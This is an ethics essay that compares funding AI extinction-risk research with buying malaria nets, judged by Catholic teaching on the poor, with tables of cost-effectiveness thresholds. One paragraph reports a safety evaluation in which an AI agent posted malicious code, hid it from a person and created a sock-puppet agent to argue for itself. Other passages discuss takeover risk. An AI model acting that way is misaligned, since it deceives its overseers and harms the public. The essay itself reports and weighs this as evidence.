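In 2026, with Leo XIV's approval, the Vatican published *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, in which the International Theological Commission makes a more general claim about who bears the risks of technology. The document is mostly about projects to enhance or replace human beings. In its conclusion, the Commission warns that humanity now faces questions so radical that they threaten its existence "as we have known it until now". In the last paragraph (164), it writes that if technological development carries serious risks, these will be "even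 greater for the weakest and most defenceless", who could be swept away as "collateral damage". It asks Christians to watch, as "humble sentinels", for what new developments do to the least powerful.

The Commission advises the Vatican's doctrinal office, and its documents lack the authority of an encyclical. It offers no evidence about AI catastrophes. It argues that technology mainly favors people who already have a lot of power, and that they may see no use for everyone else. This argument applies better to a permanent dictatorship, or to an economy that no longer needs poor people's labor, than to extinction, which would also kill the powerful.

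The phrase "collateral damage" could also be used to criticize the funder. It usually describes deaths that someone foresees and accepts in pursuit of another goal. A child's death from malaria because the money for her bed net went to AI risk research comes close to this, although the disease is what kills her.

### Counting only people now alive

Suppose the funder ignores everyone not yet born. The World Bank (2026) expects 9.8 percent of the world, or 811 million people, to live in extreme poverty this year, which implies a world population of about 8.3 billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would therefore save about 83,000 living people in expectation, including about 8,000 in extreme poverty.

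At $5,000 per life, the same billion dollars spent on nets would save 200,000 people. At the cost per life in GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, which describes a recent grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it would save about 243,000. So nets would save more than twice as many people as research would on the cautious estimate. If all the children saved by nets are extremely poor, nets would save at least 25 times as many of the poorest as research would.

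The research still falls short, but not by an enormous margin. To match 200,000 lives, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points if everyone alive counts, and by 0.025 points if only the extremely poor count. Greaves and MacAskill suggested 0.001 points as a low estimate, so the money would have to do about two and a half times as well as that in the first case and 25 times as well in the second. At the price of the Congo grant, both thresholds are about a fifth higher.

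Whether this is plausible depends on how large the danger is to begin with. The table shows what share of that danger a billion dollars of spending would have to remove.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Share of that risk the research must remove, counting everyone alive | Share it must remove, counting only the extremely poor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.024% | 0.25% |

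If the money would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred, the research does more good than nets under both ways of counting when the risk is 10 percent. When the risk is 1 percent, it does more good only if every living person counts equally, and when the risk is 0.1 percent, it does less good either way.

The right-hand column may be too strict, because the option for the poor has never applied only to people on less than $3 a day. Almost half the world lives on less than $8.30, the line the World Bank uses for somewhat richer developing countries. If all of them count as poor, the threshold falls from 0.025 points to about 0.005. That fivefold change is larger than any likely correction to the price of nets would produce.

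Other adjustments are smaller. Nets mostly save young children, who have perhaps 60 years ahead of them, while the average person alive has about 45, so counting years of life rather than lives raises the relative value of nets by about a third. Many people alive today would also die before a catastrophe late in the century, which weakens the case for research on their behalf.

The last adjustment, for diminishing returns, favors the research. A billion dollars is more than GiveWell has directed to net campaigns in its history, a total of over $600 million. The Against Malaria Foundation has a $200 million shortfall, and Giving What We Can estimates that Malaria Consortium, another charity that GiveWell recommends, could use another $100 million to $200 million a year for preventive medicine. If the first $400 million saved a life for every $5,000 and the rest saved one for every $10,000,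 the total would be 140,000 lives, and both thresholds would fall by 30 percent. A funder could avoid most of this decline in returns by spreading the money over several years.

### If the danger is near

Some people who work on AI think the danger is much larger and closer than these estimates assume. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If companies keep developing AI as fast as they can, he said, the chance is "something like a coin flip". He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

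If Christiano is right, the victims would be people alive today, including today's poor. The nets from the Congo grant will go out from 2027 through 2029, almost exactly the three years he is worried about. A child who sleeps under one of them could survive malaria and die in an AI takeover, which matters even without considering people in the far future.

Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that an AI takeover would kill many people, which is a weaker claim than that it would cause extinction. If, for illustration, a takeover would kill one person in five on average and has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next year, the expected death toll is about 166 million, around 270 times the number of people malaria kills in a year. The funder's billion would then save as many lives in expectation as it would if spent on bed nets, provided it reduced the takeover risk by one part in 800.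 If only the lives of the extremely poor are counted, it would have to reduce the risk by one part in 80.

If the chance is a hundredth of what Christiano says, the research would have to remove 12 percent of the next year's danger to match the nets. If we count only the extremely poor, the research couldn't match the nets even by removing all of that danger, because fewer than 200,000 extremely poor people would be expected to die. Counting the risk in later years would strengthen the case for the research, but the funder's decision depends on whether to believe Christiano.

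He offered the Toronto audience some evidence, which Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. During a safety evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute gave an AI agent a task, and the agent posted malicious code on a public website to complete it. When a person stood in its way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue on its behalf. This shows that an AI system will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. It is weaker evidence for a 10 percent chance of losing control of the world within a year, a figure that remains one expert's judgment.

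*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes another of Christiano's claims, that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The room was in Toronto, where most people can otherwise expect to live to about 80. In Congo, roughly 7 percent of children die before age five. But if Christiano's estimates are right, even a Congolese child may face a greater risk from an AI takeover than the risk of dying before age five.

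Even if a danger is large, however, the funder's money may do little to reduce it. Nets work well against malaria, but nobody has shown that research works nearly as well against a takeover. Patel (2026), summarizing their interview in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano himself thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. And if the dangerous systems are a year away, a three-year research grant could finish too late.

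As a remedy, he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep other countries from stealing the results, and he hopes governments will slow development down. Neither step depends mainly on money. A campaign for such rules might cost tens of millions of dollars, which would leave most of the billion for nets. A closer danger therefore gives more reason to act for the sake of people now alive, but less reason to spend a very large sum on long-term research.

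Nets also lose some of their value if the danger is near. If there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die within a few years, the nets save about 180,000 long lives instead of 200,000. That loss is too small to give even a fairly pessimistic funder a reason to stop funding malaria work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which appeared in the same week as the lectures. They agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on what the technology can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

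That is a reason to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. It doesn't rule out a takeover, which might not require publishable research. Someone who agreed with Kapoor and colleagues would still probably expect most of the danger to come later, when some of today's poor will have died or escaped poverty.

Their advice may matter more to the poor than their timeline does. They favor many defenses against AI risk, and they think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. They don't discuss resilience in poor countries, but stronger hospitals, larger grain reserves and backup power for water pumps would all improve it there. The evidence from pandemics and famines suggests that poor people die in them mainly because they lack such protections, so money spent on resilience in poor countries would help the people whom the option for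 the poor puts first.

### What caution could cost the poor

Money spent on safety research could instead buy bed nets. Slowing AI down would hurt the poor in a different way, by delaying any benefits that AI brings to poor countries. A funder who campaigned for a pause would need to consider that delay even if the campaign cost her nothing.

Today's poor could lose a great deal if work on AI risk slows AI down. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year. If faster AI would end malaria sooner, each year of delay could mean that many more deaths, three times the number that a billion dollars of bed nets would prevent. If we count everyone alive today, a one-year pause would be worth it only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.0074 percentage points. If we count only the extremely poor, and assume that all malaria victims are among them, the threshold is about 0.075 percentage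 points.

For someone with Christiano's view, those thresholds are easy to meet. If a year's pause lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save about 83 million living people in expectation, including 8 million of the extremely poor. But if the pause lowered the risk by only 0.001 points, it would save 83,000 people in expectation and might lead to more than half a million deaths, harming the people it was supposed to protect.

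However, delaying AI by a year probably wouldn't delay the end of malaria by a year. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A common reply is that clinical trials would still take years, and the researchers want to find out whether trials could be faster. In poor countries, paying for treatments and delivering them is usually a further obstacle after the trials. People have used insecticide-treated nets against malaria for decades, but hundreds of thousands of people still die because nobody has paid for or delivered enough nets. An AI system that invented a perfect malaria drug next year wouldn't solve that problem, although a cheap, single-dose vaccine would make it easier to solve.

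There is already some evidence of more ordinary benefits. In a 2024 trial in Nigeria, which the World Bank reported in 2025, secondary school students worked with an AI chatbot and a teacher in after-school sessions. After six weeks they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than other students, a large gain for such a short program. Some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons, because the other students didn't get any. In a 2025 study of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had an AI tool check their work made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The study, which OpenAI helped run, found no clear improvement in patient outcomes.

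Neither program needed a more powerful model than those that already existed. A pause on training new systems would let both expand, so poor countries could still have the tutoring available now but would miss the improvements from later models. A tax on AI use or a rule requiring every clinic to get a license would do more immediate damage. How much caution harms the poor therefore depends greatly on what it slows down.

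Economic growth could matter more to today's poor than any single program. According to the World Bank, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, mostly because of rapid growth in East and South Asia. No charity has reduced poverty on that scale. If AI produced similar growth in Africa, delaying AI would be a serious loss for poor people there.

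Growth doesn't reach everyone, though. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that world consumption has risen 70 percent since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. This comparison is slightly misleading, because anyone who rises above $3 a day drops out of the group, so the average for those who remain can't rise far. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, offers better evidence, finding that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing. The cause is often conflict and weak government, and AI-driven growth in California would not end a conflict like the one in eastern Congo.

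AI could also widen the gap between countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Low-income countries have fewer jobs that AI can assist and less of the electricity, internet access and training needed to use it. On this estimate they still gain, so a delay would mean they miss out on some growth.

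More worryingly, AI could close off the way out of poverty that earlier countries used. China, Vietnam and Bangladesh grew partly by selling goods made with cheap labor. If robots and AI systems became cheaper than a garment worker in Dhaka, the next poor country would have little to sell. In that case, slower AI development could help the poor by giving governments time to prepare. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger, and a funder shouldn't assume that poor people would choose either faster or slower development.

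### Is the money taken from the poor?

Companies, rather than philanthropists, spend the largest sums on AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025. One percent of that is $4 billion, about as much as malaria programs received from all sources in 2024. Most of the $400 billion came from company profits and investors who expect a return, so very little of it would have gone to Congo if the companies had built fewer data centers.

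Governments also give far more to poor countries than AI safety donors give in total. Official aid came to about $210 billion in 2024 and has fallen sharply since. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income to pay for defense. GiveWell has warned that expected cuts by the US President's Malaria Initiative and the Global Fund, two of the main donors, could leave large new gaps in malaria programs. A 10 percent fall in aid from its 2024 level would take about $21 billion a year from poor countries. Coefficient Giving expected to spend a little over $1 billion on AI and biosecurity in 2026. Even if all of that money would otherwise have gone to the poor, it would equal only about a twentieth of that loss.

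Coefficient Giving also pays for many nets, and it provided $212 million of the Congo grant. It said its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations grew mainly because it expects more future giving from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and from other funders. Its spending on AI and on global health therefore grew in the same year. If the AI program had been taking money from the health program, the health budget should have fallen.

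This shows that the total was rising, but the two causes may still be competing for it. At the Congo grant's cost per death averted, the $351 million that Coefficient Giving spent on AI and biosecurity in 2025 could have averted about 85,000 deaths. The $1 billion it forecast for 2026 could have averted about 240,000, or somewhat fewer once the cheapest opportunities were gone. These estimates allow for what other donors would do. GiveWell thinks that someone else would have distributed half of the Congo grant's 92 million nets anyway, and it still counts 67,000 deaths averted. As governments withdraw, other funders will buy fewer of the nets, so each dollar that goes to research instead may mean more deaths than it did before.

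Whether that money is "taken" from the poor depends on what they were owed. A donor who never planned to help them, and who gives to AI safety because the danger frightens her, hasn't diverted money from malaria work. But in Catholic teaching, the poor had a claim on her fortune before she chose any cause, because all property carries what John Paul II called a "social mortgage." That claim also applies to any money she spends on a yacht. Someone who objects to AI safety grants on behalf of the poor should therefore object at least as strongly to the much larger sums that rich people spend on themselves.

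## Which justifications for AI risk work does the principle leave open?

A funder can want to prevent human extinction without counting future generations. She might fear for the eight billion people alive now, or think that humanity has no right to destroy itself. The limiting reading allows AI risk work only if the funder can justify it without treating the poor as a quantity too small to matter, so she needs reasons like these.

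### Aquinas and human extinction

The philosopher Riedener (2021) makes the fullest Christian case of this kind in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*. He begins with the usual calculation from the number of people who could live in the future, then sets it aside and asks what follows from Thomas Aquinas's thought.

Aquinas believed that people could learn what God wants of them from the inclinations God gave them, such as those to stay alive, to have and raise children, and to seek the truth about God. No individual has to have children, so a celibate priest does nothing wrong, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. Riedener argues that if human beings wiped themselves out, they would together fail in this duty and in every part of their purpose, with no second chance.

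Nobody owes this duty to the comfortable man who might live in 2300, so it doesn't depend on whether a person who never exists can have a claim. The duty also doesn't seem to grow with the population, since a humanity of ten million would fulfill it as well as one of ten billion.

Riedener's second argument concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the worst of sins. A proud person acts as if she had powers that belong to God, including the power to decide who lives and who dies. People who died because they had built a machine they couldn't control would have badly overestimated themselves and, without meaning to, made a life-and-death decision for everyone. Riedener calls that decision astronomical in scale and counts the lives it would prevent, but the argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because a company that gambled with the lives of a single village would be guilty of the same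 sin.

The argument is weakest where it moves from killing people to preventing their births. Riedener finds no passage in which Aquinas treats contraception as a decision that belongs to God, and he doubts that humility requires a ban on it. If preventing births isn't always an act of pride, causing extinction must be wrong mostly because of the recklessness and the killing.

The third argument is about what the universe would lose if humanity died out. Aquinas held that human beings are the only bodily creatures who can know God, and that this makes them God's image. For him, a world with only one lizard enjoying the sun would lack a whole kind of goodness found in a world of flourishing societies, whereas for a utilitarian the two worlds differ only in degree. This argument doesn't depend on large numbers either. As a result, it gives no reason to prevent a disaster that would kill almost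 every poor person alive but leave a thousand survivors, because the survivors would preserve God's image on Earth.

Riedener limits his case to extinction that people bring on themselves, setting aside natural disasters, long periods of suffering, and futures in which another intelligence supersedes humanity. His case therefore doesn't fully cover the takeover that Greaves and MacAskill describe, in which the AI system outlives the people it kills and intelligence remains in the universe. Riedener asks whether the universe might even be more valuable with a more perfect form of reason in it, and leaves the question open. The argument from pride would still apply, since people would have lost control of something they made. His case also excludes a permanent dictatorship, but the option for the poor covers it.

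A believer might reply that God won't let humanity die out. Riedener answers that a driver who trusts God still has to check her brakes. He adds that the Bible contains more visions of a violent end than promises of an endless future on Earth. Roser finds a tension here in his essay for *Effective Altruism and Religion*, a collection he edited with Riedener and Huppenbauer. Effective altruists want to take control of the world and improve it, while Christianity encourages people to give up some control and trust God. Riedener doubts that this could mean Christians may check their brakes half as often as atheists.

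### A duty that comes before aid

Riedener considers the objection that extinction seems remote compared with global poverty or disaster relief, and that Aquinas taught that charity should favor the people closest to us. He replies that reducing the risk of extinction is part of the duty not to cause terrible harm, rather than a form of charity. He argues that this duty doesn't weaken with time, since an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month. He concludes that Christians may not weigh this duty against their obligation to support the poor, and that they have reason to reduce the risk even if it leaves them with considerably less money for charity.

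Riedener answers the claim of the poor in a few sentences by assigning it to a weaker kind of duty. Catholic tradition gives reasons to resist this. If a starving man may take bread without stealing it, the bread is owed to him and isn't a gift. And if leaving him unfed is killing him, as the Second Vatican Council held, then neglecting the poor breaks the same commandment Riedener relies on, and neither duty automatically comes first.

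Riedener's argument also applies to some people more than others. A driver has a duty to fix her own brakes, but a neighbor who offers to pay for the repair is being generous and may reasonably ask what else her money could do. AI companies are in the driver's position, and a funder who became rich from shares in them would be close to it. A donor who has never built an AI system or invested in one is in the neighbor's position, so her grants for safety research look like charity after all. Riedener says he is mostly asking what humanity should do collectively, not what any individual should do, which makes it harder to justify his conclusion that Christians have strong reasons to give money to the cause.

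The duty to take care has limits, too. Aquinas taught that a person may sometimes cause a harm she foresees but doesn't intend, as when she kills an attacker to save her own life. As Riedener explains the doctrine, the good she intends must be proportionate to the harm, and she must have no safer way to achieve it. A professor who speeds through a crosswalk to reach a faculty meeting fails both conditions, but the duty doesn't require him to sell his house to buy a safer car. The argument from future numbers has no comparable limit until the research becomes thousands of times less effective.

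Nobody knows where the stopping point is for AI, and Riedener's treatment of probability makes it harder to find. Aquinas thought that a rare, accidental consequence doesn't make an act worse. Riedener disagrees, because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if the chance of hitting a passerby is only 5 percent. He suggests using expected value or something like it. That is sensible for stones, but it could bring back the calculation he had put aside, because if the harm of extinction includes all the lives it would prevent, a minute risk is again out of proportion to almost any benefit.

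### Hope and neighbors

Even people who accept that they should protect later generations often do little about it. Wygnanski (2024), in *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future*, tries to explain why. He cites a forecast that human-made dangers have a 6 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and observes that repeated warnings have changed behavior very little. Love and sympathy usually depend on knowing someone, and nobody knows the people of the year 3000. He looks for a remedy in the earlier writings of Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI.

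Ratzinger distinguished hope for a better future from hope for the kingdom of God. A perfect society always belongs to some later generation, and he complained that the present is "being used up" for its sake. He compared the people who work toward it to Tantalus, who in Greek myth forever reaches for fruit he can't touch. The kingdom of God can begin now, wherever people act justly and love one another. Christians believe they form one body with everyone who has lived or will live. Wygnanski argues that this belief lets them love future people directly, without needing the promise of a magnificent civilization.

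This kind of love doesn't become a trillion times stronger when the population grows a trillionfold, so it fits the limiting reading. But Wygnanski says he wants to help people act on a moral standard, not to establish one. A funder who loves both the child in Congo and that child's distant descendants still has to decide where to spend her billion dollars.

The poor hardly appear in Wygnanski's argument. He mentions developing countries because they resist limits on emissions that would slow their growth, and he lists this next to the attachment of the rich to fossil fuels. The two are different, since a rich country may be protecting its comforts while a poor one is trying to get electricity to its clinics. Ratzinger's complaint about using up the present would be a good reason to listen to the poor country, but Wygnanski doesn't use it that way.

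Other Christians doubt that neighborly love extends so far. In an essay that Roser and colleagues summarize, Jakub Synowiec interprets a neighbor as someone we can personally affect. Today that includes everyone alive, so the funder in San Francisco is a neighbor of the child in Congo. It excludes people in the far future, and Synowiec thinks we lack the knowledge and power to treat them as neighbors. His claim about power is doubtful if people can now end human history, but preventing someone's birth isn't clearly a way of affecting her. Riedener also suspects that Christian charity is more about making people happy than about bringing happy people into existence, which is partly why he argues from other duties.

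The philosopher Lara Buchak, who wrote the foreword to the collection by Roser and colleagues, reports two worries she often heard from Christians about effective altruism. One is that maximizing the number of lives saved leaves no room to love a neighbor as an individual. The other is that planning to colonize planets means seeking salvation in human progress. Riedener and Wygnanski can avoid the second worry because neither of their arguments depends on humanity settling the galaxy. The first is harder to avoid for anyone with a limited budget, including a Catholic aid agency.

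Miller (2021), in *80,000 Hours for the Common Good*, appraises the whole effective altruism movement from a Thomist perspective. He thinks it differs enough from older forms of utilitarianism to deserve a fresh look, because it accepts a wider range of values and some moral constraints. He also describes its focus on urgent but neglected causes. That description doesn't favor AI over malaria, because malaria programs are billions of dollars short of their target and AI safety had very little money until recently.

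### What the Vatican has written about AI catastrophe

Church documents also take the danger seriously without estimating how many people might live in the future. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence, mentions researchers' fear that AI could threaten the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself" (paragraph 101) and says that the danger "demands serious attention".

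The passage is part of a discussion of war. It moves from weapons that can choose and kill a target without human help to machines that could cause large-scale destruction, and then recalls the Church's old objection to weapons that kill masses of civilians. Someone who objects to bombing a city doesn't need to estimate how many descendants its residents would have had. The same objection applies to an AI system that might kill everyone, and it covers the poor as much as the rich.

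In the next paragraph, the Vatican calls the risks of AI itself "theoretical" and says misuse by people with malicious intentions is the more immediate and pressing concern. That distinction was easier to make in January 2025, before an AI agent deceived people to finish a task in a British safety test. But this order of concern still makes sense for a Catholic funder, because she can usually say more about who would suffer from misuse and how to protect them. The Vatican later adds that the true measure of our humanity will be how we use AI to include vulnerable people and those most in need (116).

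The International Theological Commission warns more specifically about loss of control. In paragraph 38 of *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, it says that artificial general intelligence, a system able to replace human intelligence across the board, could have consequences that "risk escaping human control". People might ask AI to manage the problems that AI had created, and become unable to reverse the process. The warning is conditional on people having deliberately weakened or abandoned parts of their own intelligence. The danger it describes is closer to gradual dependence than to a sudden takeover.

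The paragraph is a poor guide to timing, because the International Theological Commission expected such a system to need quantum processors and thought it was still far off, whereas today's most capable models run on conventional chips. The Commission's moral advice doesn't depend on that forecast. In paragraph 159 it asks for human responsibility to grow along with technology, because people now face "risks never before imagined". When it expresses concern there for humanity's existence, it fears that technology will change human beings beyond recognition as well as that it will kill them.

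The two texts treat an AI catastrophe as a legitimate concern for a Catholic funder, but they contain no guidance on how much money to move from bed nets to preventing one.

### Four tests

No pope has set rules for AI safety grants, but the objections that popes, bishops and theologians have made to other plans suggest four tests for justifying AI risk work. Funders should not treat any living person as expendable or shift burdens onto the poor. They should also give the poor a say in the decision and be able to defend it to them.

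A funder writes people off if her reasons for spending money elsewhere would be just as decisive however many of those people died. Spending it elsewhere isn't enough by itself, because every budget leaves somebody without help. The argument from future numbers comes very close to being such a reason. On the smaller population estimate, $1 billion of research saves a billion lives in expectation. That is more than the 811 million people in extreme poverty, so the argument would favor the research even if the same money could save all of them from certain death. On the larger estimate, it would favor the research over saving everybody now alive.

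A longtermist could fairly reply that she has counted all 811 million people at full value and found that future people outnumber them. A doctor who saves five patients instead of one still values the one. But the doctor can imagine a case in which that patient is in the larger group, whereas on the larger estimate, no disaster among people now alive could be big enough to outweigh the risk to future people. Leo XIV's criticism of "necessary sacrifices" suggests that he would not be satisfied with counting present people at full value if their needs could never take priority.

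The test about costs comes from Francis's complaint that the poor bear the costs of climate policy, and from Benedict XVI's principle that people who use up shared resources should bear the cost. A government that cuts health aid to pay for AI research takes away aid that patients were relying on, while a new grant from a private fortune leaves the budgets of malaria programs unchanged. This distinction is imperfect because John Paul II's "social mortgage" gives the poor a claim on the private fortune too. At a minimum, money already promised to the poor should still go to them, and the companies that create the risk should be the first to pay for reducing it.

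*Magnifica Humanitas* (71–72 and 107–109) supports the other two tests. In these passages, Leo XIV criticizes a morality "determined by a few". His criticism clearly applies to a handful of companies that choose the values of systems used by a billion people, and it could also apply to a handful of donors who decide which dangers deserve money.

Communities can have a say without having a veto. If any community could block any measure, nobody could act against a global danger. The Vatican applies the Catholic principle of subsidiarity to AI. Under this principle, larger institutions should leave to smaller ones what those can do for themselves, so families, civil society, companies, governments and international organizations should each work at their proper level. A village can't supervise an AI laboratory, but its people can explain what they would lose if a net program ended, and their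 government can take part in negotiations about AI. Future people can't take part yet, so somebody has to speak for them. A mother in Congo may be as well placed to do this as a foundation's staff, since some future people will be her descendants.

Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, made a related argument at the encyclical's launch in Vatican City. He said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, including commercial and geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He asked for critics who don't share those incentives. He then named three questions on which he thought the world most needed the Church's voice, the first being "our duty to the global poor". He said that AI might displace workers on a very large scale while a few wealthy nations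 control its development, and that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with everyone else.

Olah did not mention extinction or the size of future populations. He said AI companies and rich countries owe something to the poor, which is closer to Catholic teaching than to the argument from future numbers. His admission carries some weight because his company profits from the technology. But he was asking the Church to speak up, and a bishop can speak for the poor without their taking part in a decision. He also talked about making AI go well if it is coming, while a garment worker in Dhaka might want a say in whether it comes and how fast.

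The last test is what the funder could say to the people who lose out. Suppose she has to explain her decision to a mother in a Congolese village whose child has died of malaria. The funder could say that AI might kill the mother's other children, and that the research has a reasonable chance of preventing it. The mother might doubt this, but the funder would be taking her family seriously. If the funder says instead that trillions of people may live later, she is admitting that nothing the mother could have told her would have changed the decision.

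The decision can pass without the mother's agreement. Bereaved people often reject fair decisions, and no one should expect them not to. The funder must also be able to justify its decision to poor people in the future. If AI made a dictatorship permanent, a woman living under it could ask why nobody had tried to stop it, and a funder that had spent everything on bed nets might not have a good enough answer.

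### Three proposals

Technical safety research, such as work on detecting whether an AI system is deceiving its users, can pass all four tests, depending on why and how the funder supports it. A funder writes nobody off if her reason is to protect people now alive, or if her own investments helped create the danger and she is taking due care. The research shifts no costs onto the poor if AI companies pay for it, but it does shift costs onto them if a government takes the money from a malaria program. The poor have no say if only donors and researchers in rich countries choose the projects.

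The funder's defense of the research to the mother in Congo depends on how many extremely poor people it would save. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and the money would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes, the research would save more of them than nets would, and she could honestly say that she chose the better protection for families like the mother's. She couldn't honestly say that if the chance is 0.1 percent, because the research would then save far fewer than nets would.

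Pandemic defense in low-income countries is easier to justify under the principle because it protects the people who would probably suffer most in a pandemic. It counts as AI risk work because someone could use an AI model to help design a virus. The funding would pay for protective equipment, laboratories that can identify a new virus, and clinics with enough staff to treat a sudden wave of patients. The clinics would also be useful in years without a pandemic.

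A careless program could still fail to satisfy the principle. If it hired nurses away from malaria wards to watch for viruses that mainly worry rich countries, malaria patients would lose care. If foreign donors designed it without consulting local health workers, the poor would have had no say.

Longtermists would have a different complaint. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the smaller future population, a funder who moved her money from AI safety to pandemic defense would do one 5,000th as much good. If she followed the argument from future numbers, she would neglect pandemic defense, even though it is the easiest work to justify to the poor.

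The third proposal is to deploy AI faster for the sake of billions of future people. An investor might argue that governments should drop their safety rules because AI will give these people longer and richer lives, and that this benefit far outweighs the harm to workers who lose their jobs in the meantime. Most longtermists who worry about AI would reject this, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. But the investor's argument has the same form as theirs, since both claim that a vast future benefit outweighs a present loss.

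The investor's justification fails every test. The investor is willing to sacrifice today's workers, many of whom are poor. They would bear the losses while, as Olah warned, a few wealthy countries could keep the gains. Companies and their investors would make the decision, and it would be hard to defend to a woman in Dhaka who has just lost her job at a garment factory.

The principle might permit the same policy with a different justification. If faster AI development would bring a cheap malaria vaccine several years sooner, today's poor would have a strong interest in that development, and an African government might choose it for their sake. That government would also have to consider the risk that a careless AI company would kill the children the vaccine was meant to save.

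The table compares the limiting reading with the strict one.

| Proposal and reason | Limiting reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research to protect people now alive | Allowed if it takes nothing from the poor and they have a say | Allowed if today's poor gain enough from it |
| Safety research because future numbers outweigh any present loss | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Safety research for future people, after a share for the poor that grows with their need | Allowed if it passes all four tests | Forbidden if future numbers decide how to spend the rest |
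| Pandemic defense in low-income countries | Allowed if it leaves other health care intact | Allowed |
| Faster AI for future billions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Faster AI for today's poor | Allowed if poor countries choose it and don't bear the losses | Allowed if they would gain overall |

The two readings differ most clearly on the third row. Suppose the funder spends half of her billion on nets, promises to spend more if malaria gets worse, and gives the rest to research for the sake of future people. A defender of the limiting reading could accept this, but a defender of the strict reading would point out that the second half could have saved another 100,000 children, who will die for the sake of people who may never exist.

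The limiting reading is more demanding than the strict reading in one respect. Under it, a foundation does something wrong if it funds research that benefits today's poor without asking any of them, even if the research saves their lives. The strict reading permits this.

Riedener's arguments are awkward for the strict reading because they could lead the funder to choose research over nets without appealing to the number of future people. Taken literally, the strict reading doesn't forbid this, even though the child still goes without a net. Its defenders therefore have to decide whether they object only to appeals to numbers, or to any reason for passing over the poor that isn't about their own good.

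### If the money goes to the same place

Suppose two funders each give a billion dollars to the same laboratory, one for the sake of trillions of future people and the other to protect children alive today. In both cases the laboratory does the same research, and 200,000 people whom the money could have saved die of malaria. A critic could say that limiting the reasons for funding achieves nothing. Riedener makes a similar point about limits on means. He holds that Christians may not kill, lie or steal to prevent extinction, but he thinks this makes little practical difference because research and peace agreements don't require them to.

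The two funders would respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both first believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, then learn that the chance is only 0.1 percent. If their money would still prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred, nets now save more living people than the research does, so the second funder goes back to buying nets. The first still expects to save a billion future lives, so it keeps funding the research.

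The two funders' reasons would also lead them to different projects. The second would be more interested in pandemic defense and in preventing disasters that leave most people alive but kill many of the poor. Similarly, two hospitals might each offer their last bed to the same man one night, one because he was the sickest patient and the other because he was the director's friend, but over a year they would treat very different people.

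But the critic is right about the cases in which every reason leads to the same grant. The mother in Congo still has no bed net in those cases, even if the explanation she gets is better. Of the four tests, only the one about costs directly protects money for the poor, and only money they already have or that others have promised them. A funder who wants the limiting reading to save lives has to add something like the reserved share.

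A longtermist could make the deeper objection that good outcomes matter more than good reasons. If the research prevents a catastrophe, the survivors won't care whether the funder consulted anyone or could have defended her choice in a village meeting. Consultation could also do harm. Suppose it delays the research and makes it 1 percent less effective. On the smaller population estimate, the research would then save ten million fewer lives in expectation, 50 times the number the nets would save. The delay would be even harder to defend if Christiano is right that a takeover could happen within three years.

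The result depends heavily on the ratio. Riedener cites a 2018 survey in which leaders of the effective altruism movement rated work on the far future as 33 times more effective than work on poverty. If the ratio is about 33 rather than 5,000, the same 1 percent loss does only about a third as much harm as giving up the nets. That is still a real harm, but a funder might accept it to avoid a serious mistake.

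She has good reason to worry about mistakes, because she will probably never find out whether the research worked. People can go from house to house and count the nets hanging over beds, but if humanity is still alive in 2100, nobody will be able to tell whether her grant helped. A funder who can't learn from results needs other people to correct her. Olah said that even sincere people in AI companies will always feel the influence of their incentives. Donors have incentives too, and some enjoy working on a problem that seems more important than any other in history.

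A longtermist can accept this argument, since bad judgment leads to bad outcomes. But she would treat the tests as rules of thumb and drop them whenever she was confident they did more harm than good. In Catholic teaching, the poor are entitled to a say even when giving them one makes the result slightly worse. Greaves and MacAskill also accept some rules that hold even when breaking them would bring very large benefits, but they don't think a donor who passes over the poor to reduce the risk of extinction is breaking one.
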